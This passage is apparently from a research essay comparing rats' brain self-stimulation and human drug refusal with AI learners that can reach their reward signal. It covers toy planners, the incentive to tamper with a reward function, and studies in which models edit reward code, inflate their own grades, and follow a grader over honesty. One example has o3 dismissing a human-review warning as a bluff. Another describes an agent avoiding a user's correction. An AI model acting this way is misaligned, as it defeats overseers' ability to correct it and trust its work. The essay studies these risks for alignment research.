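| Alcoholic drinks | Weak alcohol in fruit, probably for millions of years | Taste, the gut, and in some people flushing | Mostly a stronger version of something old |
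| Refined food, saccharin | Sweet and fatty foods | Taste, and for food also fullness | A stronger version of something old |

Sullivan and colleagues also consider electrical brain stimulation new to the rat. They criticize Olds and Milner's experiment because such stimulation has no natural parallel in the rat's life or ancestry. That is a fault in a study of how rats normally choose what to eat, but it is the reason to use an electrode when studying what a learner does with a route to its reward signal that evolution never prepared it for.

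Brain self-stimulation is the case least confounded by inherited defences, but it gives the least evidence about seeking, because the rats and mice didn't know what the lever would do and most of the patients were seriously ill. The best evidence about informed refusal comes from drugs, but inherited defences could explain part of it. They probably help explain why a child rejects coffee, or why a teenager refuses a second cigarette after the first one makes them sick. They explain much less about why a doctor never tries injected heroin, since she refuses it based on a description, before any bitterness or nausea could put her off.

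## What carries over to artificial learners

Rats and people keep learning all their lives, they get tired, and reward changes them whether or not they notice it. Each of these features affects what a learner does when it can reach its reward signal, and an artificial learner may have none of them. Artificial learners also lack the inherited defences that complicate the evidence from people.

### Three learners and an untried action

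Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a task that gives a reward of 1 and an action it has never tried. The untried action would set the reward to 10 but accomplish nothing else. The agent has learned to value the task at 1, and it values the untried action at 0.

The first learner explores and keeps updating. It acts at random once in every 100 choices, so it tries the new action about once in 200. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first contact raises the action's value to 0.5, the second to 0.975 and the third to 1.43, which is more than the task is worth. The third contact comes after 600 choices on average, and the chance that it hasn't happened after 2,000 is less than 0.3 percent.

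The second learner is the same, except that its developers fixed its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) before the new action became available. It still chooses that action by accident once in 200 times. After 2,000 choices, it has received the reward of 10 about ten times, but it is no more likely to choose the action than at the start.

The third learner is a planner that predicts reward. Let p be the probability it gives to the new action working. A failed attempt costs it 1, while a success brings 9 extra now and in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gain from trying the action once is

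10p − 1 + 0.9 × 9p/(1 − 0.9) = 91p − 1

The planner therefore tries the action on its first choice if it estimates the action's chance of working at more than about 1.1 percent.

| Learner | When it first takes the second action | When it comes to prefer it | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores and keeps updating | By accident, after about 200 choices | After the third contact | Contact changes what it wants |
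| Fixed weights | By accident, after about 200 choices | Never | Earlier values hold |
| Plans for reward | At once, if p is above 1.1 percent | Before any contact, if it expects the action to work | It pursues the signal once it can |

Each of the three readings can therefore be true of some machine. Rats resemble the first learner. People also keep learning, but they can foresee some of the effects. Even so, most people who know what heroin does don't behave like the third learner.

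### How machines differ from brains

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so a reward it reaches afterwards cannot retrain it. That favours the view that earlier values hold, though only because the weights are fixed. A model can still learn within a conversation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how models with fixed weights adapt to feedback in their context, much as Branwen's network did after its weights were frozen. This learning normally ends with the conversation, unless the model keeps notes or its developers train on the transcript.

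A program in training is much more likely to reach its reward signal by accident than an animal is in its lifetime, because the program can fail thousands of times and start again. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so they occasionally take unlikely actions. This kind of exploration favours the view that reaching the signal causes a learner to pursue it, provided the model's weights are still changing.

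Foresight can favour either of the other two views, depending on what the learner cares about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI to a bear cub that people train with fish. The cub behaves well until it grows into a grizzly that understands its own strength. Similarly, an AI that never had a chance to tamper with its rewards in training might later conclude that they came from a particular mechanism and decide to control it. But an AI that had come to care about the task could use the same understanding to avoid the mechanism.

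A program doesn't get tired, bored or full unless someone designs it to, so after it reaches its reward signal it lacks some of the limits that animals have. Even the rat that pressed for 20 days had to leave the lever to drink. The lack of these limits doesn't affect whether a program would seek the signal in the first place. But a program might have less to give up than a rat, which must keep pressing. An agent that could set its reward permanently in one step could then go back to its task.

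The learner may also be unable to perceive the signal. In most training, the reward goes to the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the network never receives it as an input. The reward can still shape the network, but the network can't aim at something it doesn't represent. Some models seem to represent the source of their reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, the program that scores its work, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

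Reward may also affect a model's internal activity more generally. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examines a study in which Han and colleagues trained a small language model to navigate a maze where some tiles gave reward and others took it away. The difference between the model's activity on rewarded and punished paths lined up with its representations of good and bad emotions. Williams cautions that experiments like this one don't separate pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. For the comparison with brain self-stimulation and drugs, whether the model can act to bring about the state matters more than whether the state is pleasant.

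### Which designs have a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse planners with diagrams in which arrows run from an agent's actions, through whatever those actions affect, to the reward it is trying to increase. The agent can increase that reward by changing the reward function only if a chain of arrows runs from an action, through the reward function, to the reward. A design that breaks every such chain removes the incentive to change the reward function, however capable the agent becomes. A chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

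In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Its reward is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. The agent can flip either number by stepping on a special tile, and if it visits the user, the user corrects both.

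| How the agent ranks its plans | What the best plan is |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will later receive | Set both numbers to 1 and collect rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward function, knowing that a new function would change its later choices | Avoid the user and the tiles, and collect rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring that its later choices could change | Leave the tiles alone but don't avoid the user, and so end up collecting diamonds |
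| By what the user really wants, which it has to find out | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |
| By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Collect diamonds |

Only the first agent tampers to get more reward. The second resembles Turner's person who refuses heroin because it would change what they care about, but it also avoids the user's correction for that reason. A learner that protects its values this way will also protect mistaken ones. The third is more like someone who has no reason to seek out cocaine or to guard against accidental contact with it.

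These results depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, it can in effect tape little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in the latest image will then reward the agent for diamonds that aren't there. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it taped up a picture doesn't believe a diamond is there, so it gains nothing, as long as the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Human reward doesn't work entirely like this, since people who know that saccharin has no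 calories still enjoy it.

The analysis covers what an agent with a given objective would gain. It doesn't predict which objective training will produce, so it can't settle the dispute between Turner and Branwen. A network trained on reward might rank its plans in any of these ways, or it might not plan at all.

### Models that graded their own work

Experiments on language models can show what training produces. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a model it had trained on milder ways of gaming its tasks would sometimes edit its own reward code when it could. Training had already rewarded this model for cheating, so it was not a naive learner. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the files in this study were not the ones used in actual training. Editing them therefore didn't give the model access to its real reward signal, and the study couldn't show what effect that access would have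 had.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what models learn when they can set their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, the simple rule in Branwen's example. The tasks were arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news stories. In one condition, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In a second, it still graded its answers, but its reward depended on their real quality. In a third, it gave no grade.

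When Llama's own grade set the reward for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' measured quality was only about 0.05. Without self-grading, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also prove that the best policy in this situation is always to give the top grade. If honest work earns at most r, a learner that gives itself the top grade earns at least 1 − r more at every step, or at least 0.8 more when r is 0.20. Giving the top grade also leaves all later opportunities open, so the result holds however much the learner values future reward.

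The proof doesn't establish that a learner will find this policy, but this model was very likely to, because it had to produce a grade in every round, much as Olds's rats could hardly avoid stepping on the pedal in their small box. REINFORCE then made the high grades more common. The result can be explained without assuming that the model wanted a high grade beforehand, so it fits the view that contact with the reward signal changes behaviour.

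The models also graded themselves too generously when the grade wasn't their reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the real quality by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it wasn't. More than half of the 0.92 therefore can't be due to the models' control of their reward.

The models also did not clearly give up the task for the signal. Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward, but in this condition correct answers earned no reward. More likely, Mistral could already do the arithmetic, and training put little pressure on it to stop answering correctly. The starving rats had to leave one lever to press another, whereas these models could answer correctly and still give themselves full marks.

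### Models that read about their grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a learner changes its behaviour when it merely learns what will bring reward, which nobody can test in a rat. They used unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

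Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version also followed the grader more on trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its tendency to side with users over company leaders, or the reverse, changed comparatively little.

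This is the best evidence so far that a trained learner can respond to a description of reward before receiving any reward for the behaviour described. Byrnes thinks hearsay hardly affects human brains in this way, but it may affect a language model much more, because the model learned from text.

But o3 had already had a lot of reward training, and the effect was much weaker in the early version. Experience with graders seems to have strengthened the tendency, as we would expect if contact with reward changes the learner. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one.

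A model that learns to give answers its grader scores highly doesn't have direct access to its reward either, since it still has to produce an answer to earn it. Such an answer is closer to saccharin than to an electrode, because it triggers the detector without providing what the detector was meant to detect.

We also don't know why the model does it. It could be seeking the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first more likely for current models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that researchers can't yet tell. It describes a simpler test in which o3 received an instruction and a visible hint that a different answer would get more reward. Late in the same kind of training, o3 sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that a human would review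 its reasoning, and in some cases it dismissed the warning as a bluff. The finished o3, which had also received safety training, followed the hint less often.

### Models that could change their own state

The nearest thing to self-stimulation in a language model is a tool that lets it alter its own internal activity. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) compared a model's activity while it read passages about good and bad states of mind. They then used the difference to push its activity in either direction, a method called steering. Steering is closer to a mood-changing drug than to Olds's electrode, because it isn't the reward that trained the model and can't reinforce anything permanently while the weights are fixed.

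The experimenters first exposed one model, OLMo-2-32B, to an unexplained "adjustment", then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to remove it. When first offered the tools, the model applied the strongest positive adjustment in 13.5 percent of 200 conversations. It used the same tool in 10 percent of conversations when its earlier exposure had involved no steering, so the difference could easily be chance. But when the experimenters imposed the strongest negative adjustment, the model removed it on about 35 percent of turns, compared with about 7 percent for adjustments in random directions.

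The model escaped a bad state much more readily than it sought a good one. This counts against the idea that any learner will return to a positive state once it has felt one. But the model was exposed for only two turns and its weights did not change, so the experiment is weak evidence about what repeated contact would do during training.

The link between steering and choice depended on earlier training. Berg and Kaiser steered models while the models read descriptions of one of two meaningless "zones", then let them choose between the zones. Positive steering made most of the models more likely to choose that zone, even when the visible text was the same. The effect was nearly absent in OLMo before its final stages of training, and it appeared mainly when developers trained the model on which of two answers people preferred.

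Relief was also the main motive in a hackathon project at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Two Qwen3 models could apply any of 40 steering patterns to themselves, with labels such as "focused", "blissful" and "fentanyl". They never steered themselves unprompted during ordinary tasks. When a simulated user kept rejecting their work, the smaller model steered itself in up to 68 percent of attempts. In free play, models often took doses so large that they could no longer use the tool that cleared the effects, and the researchers had to add a monitor to intervene. An animal that stimulates itself too strongly, by contrast, can usually stop pressing.

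The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes something like a superstimulus: text and images that an algorithm optimized until models preferred them to almost anything else. In contrived comparisons, models chose such a text over saving a human life. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the algorithm had optimized the text to win comparisons. Like Tinbergen's striped rod, the result shows that a stimulus can exploit a learned or evolved preference, but not that the model was seeking a reward signal.

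### The objection from evolution

One objection to any comparison between brains and machines, raised in Byrnes's exchange about cocaine, is that natural selection shaped brains over many generations. Selection may have given people concerns that no amount of reward could have taught them. If so, their refusal of drugs is poor evidence about what a machine would do after a few months of training.

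Turner, writing as TurnTrout, has a related complaint about comparisons with people. In 1902 the Hanoi government offered to pay for rat tails, which led people to farm rats. He points out that those people already wanted money, while an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is only changed by it.

Both objections are much weaker for what a learner does after it first reaches its reward signal. Rats did not evolve to respond to electrodes, and reward learning is enough to explain why they return to the lever. The same kind of learning led Llama, which has no evolutionary history, to inflate its grades. Evolution may still explain details such as how drugs sensitize the dopamine system, but there is no reason to expect those details in a machine.

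The objection mostly succeeds for refusal before contact. The best reply is that language models also have an inheritance, because they learn from human writing before anyone rewards them. Berg and Kaiser found that OLMo already represented good and bad states at that stage. A model could also pick up people's wariness of addiction from that writing, but it could equally pick up the idea of pursuing reward, as Turner now accepts.

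Developers also select among models, and they can discard one that tampers with its reward signal. But they often test a model with another grader, and a model that had learned to do whatever graders reward could pass. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model behaves identically to one that serves its developers whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Evolution's selection didn't have this weakness because it depended on whether animals survived and reproduced, and a rat that got its reward without eating would starve.
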